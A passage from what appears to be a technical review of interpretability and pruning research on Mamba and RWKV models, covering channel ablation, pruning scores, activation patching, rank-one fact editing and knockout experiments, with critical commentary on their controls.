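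The recency effect needs no special channels, since recent tokens have gone through fewer decay steps. Consistent with this explanation, inserting random tokens between the list and the query lowered recall at all positions, particularly for the last statements.

### Choosing channels by their effects

Selecting channels and testing them on the same data exaggerates their importance. Suppose that removing any one of the 1,536 inner channels in a block of Mamba-130m has no effect on recall accuracy on average. In a particular sample of prompts, the measured effects would still vary by chance, say with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The 15 channels with the largest measured losses would then show an average loss of about 5.3 points. Rerunning the same prompts would reproduce this loss exactly, but new prompts would give an average near zero. Comparing the selected channels with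 random ones doesn't correct the error, because the random channels weren't chosen for their apparent effect.

Testing on new prompts removes this bias, but the task is still the same. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also changes the task, selecting neurons on one task and measuring the damage on others. The paper leaves out tests on the original task because they "would trivially show an effect".

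Airlangga and colleagues avoid the worst of the problem because they select channels by their decay rather than by their effect on accuracy. But they computed the decays from a single input, so they might have selected somewhat different channels with another list. The results for Mamba 1.4B are more vulnerable to the problem, because the researchers compared several thresholds and numbers of layers, chose the combination with the largest drop in first-position recall, and used it for the tests at different list lengths. The drop at those settings is probably larger than it would have been at settings chosen in advance.

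Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, selected channels by their influence on the answer itself. Their prompts repeat one token among random others, and the measure of recall is the probability of the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. For each coordinate u(c) of a block's update to the residual stream, they calculated

score(c) = average of |u(c) · ∂ log p(correct token) / ∂u(c)|

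and set the highest-scoring coordinates to zero. These are residual coordinates of one block's output, whereas Airlangga and colleagues intervened on inner channels. The table gives the percentage of the recall signal lost after removing selected coordinates, followed by the loss for the same number of random ones. It treats the paper's positive values as losses, as the paper's text implies, so a negative number means that recall improved.

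| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130m | 68 / −92 | 98 / 6 | 94 / 58 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 11 / 36 | 93 / 11 | 90 / 39 |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | −17 / 10 | 68 / 43 | 97 / 59 |

RecurrentGemma is a different recurrent design that also uses attention. At 5% and 10%, the selected coordinates clearly matter more than random ones. At 1% the results are erratic, and in two of the three models random removal does more damage. These results only weakly support the idea that a few coordinates do the copying. Removing a random 10% also reduces each model's signal by more than a third, so the rest of the vector contributes too.

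A high score on such a measure doesn't show that a channel stores the answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied a related gradient method to factual prompts in a transformer. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the prompts asked for different facts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons increased the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. In Bajaj and colleagues' experiment, removal did reduce recall once it covered 5% of coordinates. But they measured only recall, so those coordinates might be equally important for ordinary text.

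### The lack of single-channel studies of RWKV

No published study appears to have interpreted or removed single channels in RWKV's time mixing or single neurons in its channel mixing. Paulo and colleagues studied RWKV with methods that use the whole activation vector. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work on Mamba and RWKV as analysing the vectors that a layer produces. Channel mixing would be a natural place to start because it is RWKV's counterpart to the MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons in transformers are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

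The closest work to a single-channel study of time mixing is a plot by Peng and colleagues of the decay factors e^(−w(c)) of all channels in an RWKV version 4 model with 169 million parameters. The plot shows how quickly information decays in each channel, but not what the channel contributes to the model's output. Several factors in the last layers are at or very near 1, and many in the first layer are near 0. Peng and colleagues suggest that the last layers preserve information throughout the text while the first layer performs local operations such as parsing. They caution that the pattern is partly due to how they initialized the model.

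The selection rule of Airlangga and colleagues would be easy to apply to the constant decays of RWKV-4, but it would mean something different there. Each channel outputs a weighted average, so a decay factor of 1 does not preserve the first token's value intact. Ignoring the bonus for the current token, if all 32 tokens of a list have equal keys, the first contributes only 1/32 of the average. To dominate the average, it would need a much larger key than the later tokens.

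*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) shows that the decays affect how RWKV uses earlier tokens. With the learned decays, time mixing began to concentrate its weight on a few earlier tokens halfway through the layers. When the researchers removed the decay, apparently in all channels at once, and reran the model, this began 17% of the way through. Changing the decays one channel at a time would show whether a few channels account for the shift.

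## What pruning shows about unequal channels

Pruning makes a trained model smaller or faster. Engineers give each unit a score that estimates how much the model's performance depends on it, remove the units with the lowest scores, and measure how much worse the model becomes. As an experiment on the units, pruning covers far more of them than the single-channel removals described above, but it shows only how much a set of units matters, not what any of them does.

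Pruning papers mostly report the damage as perplexity or accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. Accuracy usually comes from multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing. Many papers also retrain the pruned model, so the remaining units can compensate for the missing ones.

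### When two channels carry the same signal

Suppose two inner channels both hold +1 inside a quotation and −1 outside it, and the model predicts one of two equally common next tokens based on the sign of the channels' sum. It gives the correct token a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−|sum|)).

| Channels removed | Sum | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ±2 | 100% | 1.14 |
| either one | ±1 | 100% | 1.37 |
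| both | 0 | 50% | 2.00 |

Removing either channel alone does not change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 50 percentage points. An engineer who tests the channels one at a time would score both at zero and might then delete both. An engineer who scores them by their average absolute value would give each a 1 and keep both. Testing again after each removal avoids deleting both, because the second test would show that accuracy now depends on the remaining channel.

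The redundancy disappears if the units are directions. The direction (1, 1) carries the whole signal, and the activations have no component along (1, −1). Pruning (1, 1) therefore removes the signal, while pruning (1, −1) has no effect, regardless of the order in which they are pruned.

### Pruning state dimensions

Several papers on Mamba remove state dimensions and call them channels. They delete memory slots but leave the inner channels themselves in place.

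Al Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues (2025), in *PerfMamba*, score state dimension j in each layer by its average step size:

score(j) = average over tokens of Δ(t,j)

In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, using the method to remove up to 30% of the state dimensions reduced accuracy on four benchmarks by an average of only 0.7%. At 90%, accuracy fell from 57% to 25% on ARC-Easy, from 37% to 28% on HellaSwag and from 65% to 60% on PIQA. It stayed at 20–22% on OpenBookQA, where even the intact model did no better than guessing among the four options. The 25% on ARC-Easy is also no better than guessing.

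The experiment has no random-removal control, so it shows that the model can do without some state dimensions but not that the score finds the right ones. The score is also open to doubt because Mamba-2 computes one step size per head, not one per state dimension, so it is unclear what the averages refer to. The score also counts a small Δ as inactivity, but a small Δ goes with long retention, and Airlangga and colleagues found that recall of early statements depends on channels with long retention. None of the four benchmarks tests recall over a long text.

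Tuo and Wang (2025), in *SparseSSM*, derive their score from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum, setting a parameter w to zero raises the loss by about ½Hw², where H is the second derivative with respect to w. They apply this to a(c,j) = log |A(c,j)|, the form in which Mamba stores the decay rate of slot j in inner channel c, and simplify the result to

score(c,j) = a(c,j)² · Σ over t of h(t−1,c,j)²

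The simplification treats the factor (ΔA)² e^(2ΔA) as roughly constant, but at Δ = 0.1 it is about 13 times larger for A = −16 than for A = −1. Tuo and Wang rank the entries separately at each token position, then set to zero the half that are most often among the lowest.

In Mamba-370M, this raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 14.3 to 19.3, while average accuracy on five benchmarks stayed at 47.5%. (In the example above, removing one of the duplicate channels also increased perplexity without affecting accuracy.) Ranking the entries by the size of a(c,j) alone gave a perplexity of 291 and an accuracy of 42.1%. This experiment also had no random control, but the large gap between the two rankings with the same share pruned shows that the entries are unequal.

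Changing a(c,j) to zero makes A equal −1, because e⁰ = 1, but leaves the slot in place. At Δ = 0.1, a slot with A = −8 goes from keeping 45% of its contents per token to keeping 90%, while a slot whose A was already near −1 hardly changes. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs a slot's particular decay rate, and can't show whether it needs the slot itself.

In another version of the method, Tuo and Wang add up each state dimension's scores over all the inner channels and delete the whole dimensions with the lowest totals. Deleting half of the state dimensions in Mamba-370M gave a perplexity of 18.1 and an accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 117 and 38.0% when they ranked by a(c,j) alone. The zeroed entries had clustered in certain state dimensions, which encouraged them to try this because they interpret the clustering as redundancy. Initialization probably contributes to the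 clustering, because state dimension j starts with the same decay rate, and therefore the same a(c,j)², in every inner channel.

The clearest evidence that state dimensions are unequal comes from a much larger model. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, compressed Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120.7 billion parameters and combines 40 Mamba-2 blocks with attention and mixture-of-experts blocks. (A mixture-of-experts block sends each token to a few of its many small networks.) Their score uses the fact that an inner channel's output is a sum over its slots, and that multiplying by the gate keeps it a sum:

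g(t,c) y(t,c) = Σ over j of g(t,c) C(t,j) h(t,c,j)

The score of state dimension j is the average absolute value of its term over all the heads in a group and 67 million tokens. The researchers measured the terms just before the block's normalization step because, after it, the output no longer splits exactly into one term per state dimension. They then kept the 96 highest-scoring of the 128 state dimensions in each of eight groups.

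Before any retraining, the model pruned in this way had an accuracy of 68.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 7.4 for a model that lost the same number of state dimensions at random. If the state dimensions were interchangeable, the two results should have been about the same.

Distillation, which trains the pruned model to reproduce the original's predictions, then closed the gap. This training could evidently adapt the state dimensions left after random removal to do what was required. With much heavier pruning, selection by contribution still performed better after distillation. The inequality between state dimensions therefore depends partly on the particular trained weights, and further training can make an essential dimension replaceable.

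The score can also overstate a state dimension's importance. If two dimensions always contribute +5 and −5 to the same output, removing both changes nothing, yet each has an average absolute contribution of 5.

### Pruning inner channels, heads and blocks

Ghattas, Hassid and Schwartz (2025), in *On Pruning State-Space LLMs*, removed inner channels as well as state dimensions. Three of their four models had learned from transformers by distillation, and the other was an ordinary Mamba-2. Their score estimates how much the loss would change if a unit's weights w became zero, using the second-order approximation

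−g · w + ½ w · Hw

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. They computed it from 20 samples of WikiText-2. To remove an inner channel, they cut its weights in the input projection, the gate, the convolution and the output projection. (The text describes removing some channels within each head, although the caption of a diagram in the paper could also mean whole heads.)

The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks before any fine-tuning. The percentages in brackets are the share of the Mamba components' parameters that each removal took away. The last column comes from WANDA, a method that scores each weight by its size times the size of the activation it multiplies.

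| Model | Intact | 25% of state dimensions removed | 25% of inner channels removed | 50% of single weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Mamba-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.58 (10%) | 0.40 (25%) | 0.57 |
| HLM-3B | 0.64 | 0.30 (20%) | 0.30 (5%) | 0.63 |
| Smol-Mamba-1.9B | 0.61 | 0.59 (13%) | 0.29 (5%) | 0.56 |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | 0.60 | 0.53 (0.5%) | 0.29 (24%) | 0.33 |

Guessing would score about 0.29 on these six benchmarks, so removing a quarter of the inner channels left three of the models with almost no measurable ability. Fine-tuning brought Phi-Mamba back to 0.54 but the other three only to between 0.30 and 0.32. The comparison with state dimensions is uneven because the two kinds of pruning removed different numbers of parameters, as the bracketed figures show. In Smol-Mamba, however, removing inner channels took away fewer parameters and still did far more damage, so the number of parameters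 can't explain the difference there.

These results don't show how features are distributed across the inner channels. If each channel carried its own feature, removing a quarter of the channels would destroy a quarter of the features. If every feature were a direction spread evenly over many channels, the same removal would weaken all the features and change the interference between them. Either effect could ruin a model when it happens in every block at once. The experiment also had no random control, so it doesn't establish that the removed inner channels were less important than the ones kept.

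Another method in the same paper did much better by removing whole heads, each of which is a set of inner channels. It adapts FLAP, which scores units by how much their activations fluctuate and adds a constant to replace the removed units' average contribution. It also removes different numbers of heads from different layers. Without fine-tuning, Phi-Mamba kept an accuracy of 0.57 and Smol-Mamba 0.51 after losing 26% of the parameters in their Mamba components. The other two models still collapsed.

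The constant may account for part of the difference. A channel that always holds 5 provides no information about the text, but later weights rely on the 5. Setting the channel to zero therefore damages the model, while replacing it with its average does not. The measured importance of a channel thus depends on what replaces it.

Ghattas and colleagues also merged neighbouring heads by averaging their weights, which would have barely affected performance if the neighbours had been near-copies. Halving the number of heads this way lowered Phi-Mamba's score to 0.34 and the other models' scores to 0.29 or 0.30. This rules out near-identical neighbours, but heads further apart could still carry the same signal, and neighbours could encode the same signal with different weights.

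Much larger units are the subject of Muñoz, Yuan and Jain (2025), in *Mamba-Shedder*. They remove whole blocks, or only the SSM module, which is the recurrence inside a block. The score is a direct measurement:

score(u) = perplexity of the model without unit u

The method calculates each unit's score on a set of instructions and answers, removes the unit with the lowest score, and then rescores the remaining units. Rescoring would show whether removing one of two redundant units had made the other essential. The method takes a lot of computation when the units are small, because there are more of them and each score needs its own run of the model.

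The table gives perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, followed by average accuracy on seven tasks.

| Removed | Mamba-2.8B | Mamba2-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.23 / 59.9% | 4.10 / 60.2% |
| 14 of 64 blocks | 7.51 / 53.8% | 11.53 / 52.8% |
| 16 of 64 SSM modules | 9.23 / 49.8% | 4.26 / 59.8% |
| 24 of 64 SSM modules | 22.55 / 44.1% | 14.95 / 55.5% |

Mamba-2 performed almost as well with a quarter of its recurrences removed, but the original Mamba did not. The pruning experiments had no random control, and they tested thousands of inner channels at a time. Some channels in a removable block may therefore be useful on their own, and many in an essential block may do nothing.

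Muñoz and colleagues also prune "MLP channels", but these are the hidden units of ordinary transformer MLPs in Zamba2, a model that mixes Mamba-2 and transformer blocks. According to the published algorithm, each step tests the effect of cutting the last group of channels from each MLP, then shortens the MLP where the cut does the least harm. The scores therefore compare MLPs and do not rank the channels within each one. In one comparison at about 10% compression, adding this pruning to the removal of larger parts raised accuracy from 64.5% to 66.3% but slightly worsened perplexity, from 5.01 to 5.45.

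For RWKV, the closest evidence concerns the hidden entries of channel mixing. *RWKV-edge* (2024) counted how many of these entries were zero while a small model generated 200 tokens, and reports about 83% overall. The aim was to avoid loading the weights of inactive entries into memory. The count is weak evidence about importance, because an entry that is zero on 83% of tokens may be essential on the other 17%, and different entries may be zero at each token.

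### Important weights are not important channels

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments*, report that about 20% of a Mamba model's parameters hold 80% of the total importance. The unit here is a single weight w, with the score

score(w) = |w| · |∂L/∂w|^α

where L is the loss and α is usually about 1. They removed the lowest-scoring weights gradually, retraining as they went. With half the weights gone, the perplexity of a 130-million-parameter Mamba on WikiText-103 rose from 24.1 to 24.9, compared with 25.8 when they ranked by |w| alone. With 70% gone it was 26.3. They also masked weights at random and write that performance stayed reasonable up to 50%.

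The 80% is a share of the summed scores, not of the model's ability, and it doesn't imply that a few channels matter more than the rest. Each inner channel of Mamba-130m has 768 weights on its input from the residual stream. If the important 20% of weights were spread evenly, every inner channel would have about 154 of them, and all the channels could be equally important.

The last column of the table from Ghattas and colleagues shows that the two questions can have very different answers. HLM and Smol-Mamba stayed within 0.05 of their original accuracy after losing half of their individual weights. Removing a quarter of their inner channels, only 5% of the parameters, reduced both models to about chance. The dispensable weights evidently did not belong to dispensable channels, or at least not to the channels that the score selected.

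The papers also disagree about where the important weights are. Shihab and colleagues conclude that the recurrence's parameters are more critical than the linear projections. But in their test, removing half of the recurrence's parameters raised perplexity from 19.8 to 20.2, while removing half of the projections' weights raised it to 21.8. The projections contain more weights, however, so this test removed more of them. In Mamba-370M, Tuo and Wang found the input projection most sensitive and the output projection second. Perplexity was 16.3 after removing half of the input projection's weights and 15.2 after removing half of the output projection's. Ghattas and colleagues found the output projection far more sensitive than the input projection in Mamba-2-2.7B. Both projections mix channels, so their sensitivity is not evidence for using the single channel as a unit.

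### Comparing channels with random directions

If pruning the same share of units has very different effects depending on which units are removed, the units are not interchangeable. Bercovich and colleagues show this convincingly for state dimensions. Quantization studies also find large activations in individual channels, which is another sign that channels are unequal.

A channel may be important because it responds to many features, so importance doesn't imply a single meaning. In the French, quotation and date example, the average absolute value is 0.67 for channel 1 and 0.58 for channel 2 if the three features are equally common. Channel 1 ranks first by this score, and it is the channel that responds to all three features.

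Nor does unequal importance show that channels are better units than directions. Suppose the activations of two channels have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 at right angles to it, and the strong direction lies 30 degrees from the first channel's axis. The variances of the two channels are then

9 · cos²30° + 1 · sin²30° = 7

9 · sin²30° + 1 · cos²30° = 3

The two channels clearly have unequal variances, but only because a direction aligned with neither contributes a different amount to each. The variances would also be unequal along almost any other pair of axes.

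The Mamba studies above lack a control for this, which would be to score randomly rotated directions in the same way as the channels. A researcher would draw a random orthogonal matrix R, compute Rv for each activation vector v, and score the entries of Rv. Removing the lowest-scoring directions means replacing v with

v′ = Rᵀ M R v

where M is a diagonal matrix with zeros for the removed directions and ones for the rest. With R equal to the identity, this is ordinary channel pruning. The researcher would repeat the test with several random rotations and compare the damage at each share removed.

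If removing low-scoring channels did much less damage than removing low-scoring random directions, the unimportant part of the activations would be concentrated in particular channels, and the coordinate axes would be special. Equal damage would mean that the channel scores are no more unequal than arbitrary axes would produce. Arbitrary axes produce very unequal scores when one direction dominates the activations, because random directions differ widely in how much of it they contain. When many directions have similar strength, each random direction contains a little of all of them, so the scores are nearly equal.

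The control would be easy to run on the state dimensions of Nemotron-3-Super, because applying the same rotation to B and C after the SiLU rotates the slots of a Mamba-2 head without changing its output. The researcher could then compute the same contribution score for each rotated slot. For inner channels, the researcher could rotate the gated vector just before the output projection, remove directions and rotate back. This works even though earlier operations single out the channels, because the test changes only the activations and doesn't have to fold the rotation R into the model's weights.

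Bercovich and colleagues did compare coordinates with directions in another part of the same family of models. Each mixture-of-experts block compresses the residual stream to 1,024 numbers, processes them with the experts, and expands the result. The researchers reduced both the compressed input and the compressed output to 896 numbers in every block and measured the language-modelling loss without retraining.

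| What they removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.937 |
| the 128 coordinates with the lowest average absolute activation | 1.024 |
| 128 random coordinates | 1.013 |
| the 128 coordinates with the highest average absolute activation | 1.763 |
| all but 896 directions, chosen to preserve the layer's computation | 0.979 |

Removing the highest-scoring coordinates did about ten times as much damage as removing random ones, so the coordinates are very unequal. But the compressed vectors lie between matrices that could absorb any rotation, so the architecture does not favour any particular coordinates. Coordinates can therefore differ greatly in importance without a privileged basis, although the optimizer may have favoured some during training.

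Keeping well-chosen directions also worked better than keeping any of the tested sets of coordinates. With 768 numbers kept, the gap was wider, with a loss of 1.050 for directions and 1.234 for the coordinates with the largest activations. This comparison isn't the random control, because the method searches for good directions and has more options than it would choosing among 1,024 coordinates. The experiment also took place outside the Mamba blocks, where no recurrence or gate acts on each coordinate separately.

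## Locating factual recall by patching activations

Activation patching gives better evidence than pruning of what information a unit carried on a particular prompt. Pruning deletes the unit and shows only how much worse the model becomes without it. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt. If the model's answer shifts towards the answer for that other prompt, the activation carried part of what distinguishes the two prompts.

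Sen Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to study how Mamba-2.8b recalls facts, and ran the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Each test takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and predicts "basketball", and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, Pelé replaces Michael Jordan in the prompt, and the model predicts "soccer". The patched run uses the Pelé prompt again, but at one layer and one token the researchers replace an activation with the saved one from the clean run. All later steps use the new value.

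The indirect effect (IE) of the activation is the share of the difference between the first two runs that the patch restores:

IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. If p were 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run, the indirect effect would be (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.6. Some earlier studies corrupted the subject with random noise, which can produce activations that would never occur on real text. Swapping one name for another avoids this.

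Unlike a successful probe, a high indirect effect shows that the model uses something in the activation. But the activation may not contain the word "basketball". It might only identify the subject as Jordan, with later layers determining the sport.

### An early site and a late site

Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged the indirect effect over 400 facts from six relations, including capital cities, company headquarters and athletes' sports. For each fact, they chose the second subject from the same relation and made sure it had a different answer.

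Restoring the whole residual vector had a strong effect at two sites. The early site is the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the late site is the last token of the prompt in the later layers. The late site is unsurprising because the prediction depends on the final residual vector at that token, so restoring that vector must restore the answer. The early site is more informative because it shows that by the middle layers, the model has not yet passed everything it needs about Jordan to the later tokens. Otherwise, restoring the vector at "Jordan" in those layers would come too late to help. Earlier work had found the same early site in GPT models.

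The researchers then patched three vectors inside the Mamba block, each in a window of ten neighbouring layers. Patching the block's output had strong effects at both sites. The recurrence's output mattered mainly at the late site, much like attention output in a transformer. The gate had a very weak effect, though it was stronger at the early site than at the late one. In Pythia, MLP outputs matter at the early site and not at the late one, but no vector in Mamba showed a comparably strong effect at the early site alone.

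In another experiment, the researchers restored the residual vector at one token but blocked one of the three inner vectors there by holding it at its corrupted values in every layer. If this lowers the indirect effect, the restored vector was acting partly through the blocked one. At the last subject token, blocking any of the three lowered the effect substantially in layers up to about 27. The drop was largest for the block's output, followed by the gate and then the recurrence. Since the block computes its output from the other two, blocking the output also blocks their contributions.

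At the last prompt token, the residual vector's indirect effect was negligible up to layer 46 and then jumped to 1.0. Blocking the recurrence or the block's output at that token lowered the effect in layers 47 to 50. So the answer depends on the vector at the subject up to about layer 46 of 64, and on the vector at the last token after that. This division is sharper than in Pythia.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also subtracted the separate effects of the recurrence and the gate from the effect of the block's output. This left a large remainder at the early site, which they attribute to the output matrix. But the block multiplies the recurrence's output by the gate, and this multiplication alone could produce a remainder. Suppose that in one inner channel the recurrence's output and the gate are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one alone gives a product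 of 0, so the separate effects are zero. Restoring both gives a product of 1, so the remainder is the whole effect, even though the output matrix has the same weights in both runs.

### Reading a relation with a linear map

Patching shows where the model holds information about a subject, but not how later layers turn it into an answer. For this, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether a simple formula could replace the later layers. Let s be the residual vector at the last subject token, and let F(s) be the vector from which the model predicts the answer for a given relation, such as "plays the sport". The approximation is

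F(s) ≈ β J s + b

where J is a matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each entry of F for a small change in each entry of s. The researchers averaged J and the offset b over five examples and restricted J to a limited rank, so that it reads only a limited number of directions from s. They chose this rank, the scale β and the layer that supplies s by searching over many combinations.

Faithfulness is the share of facts for which the formula gives the correct answer. It was above 50% for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. The formula did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers.

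For those ten relations, a few fixed directions in the subject's vector are often enough to recover the answer. This is evidence that directions are a useful unit, but not evidence against single residual coordinates, because the formula could in principle give most of its weight to a few of them. Mamba's architecture gives little reason to expect this, since its matrices can absorb a rotation of the residual stream.

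### Changing a fact with a rank-one edit

ROME (rank-one model editing), a method that researchers had designed for transformers, treats a weight matrix as a table that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that enters the matrix at the last subject token, and the value is the vector that comes out. To make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", ROME first searches for a value v that produces this answer without much effect on unrelated facts, such as Joe Biden's country. It then changes the matrix W so that the key k gives v:

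Δ = (v − Wk) uᵀ / (u · k), with u = C⁻¹k

The new matrix is W + Δ, where Δ has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector. The matrix C is the covariance of the keys W usually receives, and it steers the edit away from directions that many other keys share.

A case with two channels shows what such an edit changes. Let W and C both be the identity, so that u = k and the matrix initially returns every key unchanged. Let k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). Then v − Wk = (0.4, −0.8), and since k has length 1, the update is the product of this column with the row (0.6, 0.8). The edited matrix has the rows

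(1.24, 0.32)

(−0.48, 0.36)

The edited matrix maps (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), as intended, and still maps (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the key, to itself. But it now maps an input in the first channel alone, (1, 0), to (1.24, −0.48), and an input in the second alone, (0, 1), to (0.32, 0.36). Changing the response to one direction therefore changes the response to every channel that has a nonzero entry in the key.

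An engineer could also insert the value through a single channel. Adding (0.67, −1.33) to the first column of W and leaving the second alone maps (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0). However, this edit maps (0.8, −0.6) to (1.33, −1.67), changing an output that the rank-one edit preserves. With real keys, the damage would depend on how often other subjects use the chosen channel.

Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME separately to three matrices in each Mamba block: the one that feeds the convolution and recurrence, the one that feeds the gate, and the output matrix. For each matrix and layer they tested 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of false replacements for true facts. They measured three things and combined them as a harmonic mean:

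- efficacy: how often the new answer becomes more probable than the old one
- generalization: how often this also holds for paraphrases of the prompt
- specificity: how often similar subjects keep their own answers

Edits to all three matrices reached high scores across a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the recurrence's input matrix generalized poorly in the early layers. Edits to the gate's matrix dropped suddenly in efficacy and generalization at some middle layers. Scores for both the gate and output matrices fell after about layer 43. The output matrix did best overall, with better generalization than the other two and competitive specificity.

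The researchers connect this to the patching results, in which the block's output had a stronger effect at the last subject token than the gate did. The output matrix's position probably helps too, because it writes its value straight to the residual stream. A change to the recurrence's input matrix must first pass through the convolution, the SiLU and the recurrence, and can also alter Δ, B and C.

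Successful edits are weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. The same edit worked through three different matrices and in many layers, and Sen Sharma and colleagues point to earlier work on transformers in which the sites identified by patching weren't always the best to edit. Successful edits also don't show that facts are stored as directions, because ROME always edits along a direction. For the output matrix of Mamba-2.8b, the key has 5,120 inner channels and the value has 2,560 residual coordinates, so an edit can change 13.1 million weights. The study did not compare these edits with ones restricted to a few inner channels, which would test whether an edit needs to change that many weights.

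### Cutting the connection between two tokens

Researchers can use attention knockout to trace how a fact moves between tokens in a transformer. Attention gives each pair of tokens a weight that sets how much information passes from the earlier token to the later one. Setting the weight for one pair to zero blocks the direct transfer between those two tokens but leaves the transfers between other pairs in place.

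Mamba's recurrence has weights similar to a transformer's attention weights, one for each pair of tokens in each inner channel, so a researcher can calculate an earlier token's contribution exactly and subtract it. Sen Sharma and colleagues did this in Mamba-2.8b and found that the model could often still refer to that token.

They attribute this to the short convolution, which runs before the recurrence and covers four tokens. Information about token s therefore also enters the recurrence at the next three tokens. The SiLU after the convolution makes it hard to work out how much of those three inputs comes from token s, so there is no simple amount to subtract.

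They used mean ablation instead. They replaced the whole vector entering the convolution, at a chosen token and in a window of ten layers, with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This prevents the token from passing token-specific information into the convolution and recurrence in those layers, but it affects every later token, not just one. They measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer on 700 facts.

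Ablating the subject's tokens reduced the probability most in the earliest layers and in layers 43 to 48. In the earliest layers, the model presumably has to combine the several tokens of a name. The drop in layers 43 to 48 is consistent with the patching results, which showed the late site taking over at that point. Ablating only the last subject token had a separate effect around layers 20 and 21. Ablating the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, reduced the probability by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

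In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to the direct method. They set the recurrence's weight to zero for particular pairs of tokens in nine neighbouring layers of Mamba, Mamba-2 and Falcon Mamba. For Mamba-2, they had to rewrite the recurrence to calculate the weights explicitly, because the usual code avoids this to save time. The main test used 672 facts that all the models recalled correctly.

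Cutting the connection from the subject to the last token clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer in every model, including the transformers used for comparison. The effect was strongest in the later middle layers, at roughly 70% of the depth. In Mamba-2.8b, the layers that Sen Sharma and colleagues identified by mean ablation lie between 67% and 75% of the depth, so two different interventions identified the same region.

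The new method does not stop the convolution from passing information on. Endy and colleagues say their method cannot explain the convolution, and they answer the earlier objection by saying that the simple version still reproduces the patterns seen in transformers. This is reasonable for the subject, since the probability fell despite any leakage. If cutting a connection had little effect, the result would be harder to interpret, because the information might have reached the last token through a neighbour of the token they cut off.

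Endy and colleagues found that Mamba depends on the relation's tokens mostly in the later layers, whereas mean ablation in the other study showed an effect in the early and middle layers. Both findings can be right, because mean ablation also stops the relation's tokens from passing information to each other and to the rest of the prompt, while Endy and colleagues' knockout cuts only those tokens' connection to the last token.

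A change in an answer's probability after a knockout need not mean that the model gained or lost a fact. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of the original Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to almost 1, whatever it had been before. They traced the rise to the final layer alone but could not explain it. The test contained only facts that the model already got right, so the intervention may simply have made the model more confident in its first choice.

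### Dividing inner channels by how fast they forget

The knockout study tested groups of channels as well as whole vectors. Endy and colleagues call each inner channel a "feature" and sort the channels of a layer by the size of exp(A), the part of the decay that doesn't depend on the input. They call the third of the channels with the slowest decay context-dependent and the third with the fastest decay context-independent. They then cut the connection from the subject to the last token in only one of these groups.

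Cutting connections from the subject's tokens in only the slow third of channels had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fast third had little or no effect. This pattern held for the tested sizes of Mamba and Mamba-2 and for Falcon Mamba. For connections from the relation's tokens, the first token or the last token, cutting the slow third and cutting the fast third gave similar results.

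This shows that the slow inner channels carry most of what the recurrence moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. But the result is close to what the equations would predict, because a fast channel retains almost nothing of the subject by then. As with the experiment by Airlangga and colleagues, a stronger test would compare equally slow channels with each other, in this case to see whether some matter for facts and others don't.

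The sorting rule is also crude because it ignores the step size Δ. A slot with A = −1 and Δ = 3 keeps 5% of its contents, and one with A = −8 and Δ = 0.01 keeps 92%, yet the rule would class the first slot as slower. In the original Mamba, all inner channels start training with the same values of A, so the ranking reflects only differences that arose during training. In Mamba-2, the channels in a head share a decay, so the rule sorts heads instead of channels.

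Endy and colleagues suggest that engineers could safely prune the fast channels. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it cut only long connections, and a channel that forgets quickly can still be essential for processing neighbouring words.

### A causal trace in RWKV

In the paper that introduced RWKV, Peng and colleagues ran a small patching experiment on a version 4 model with 430 million parameters. They gave the model a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, corrupted the subject with noise, and restored the activations of one layer at one token at a time. They measured how much each restoration brought back the answer "Paris".

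They conclude that the model retrieves the fact in layer 4, as soon as it has read "The Eiffel". The information then moves up through the layers, passes from token to token mostly in layer 20, and reaches the last layer at the end of the prompt. Mamba similarly processes the subject first and moves the result to the end of the prompt in later layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that any model that reads from left to right will develop such a pattern, because it can't recognize the subject until it reaches the end of the subject's name.

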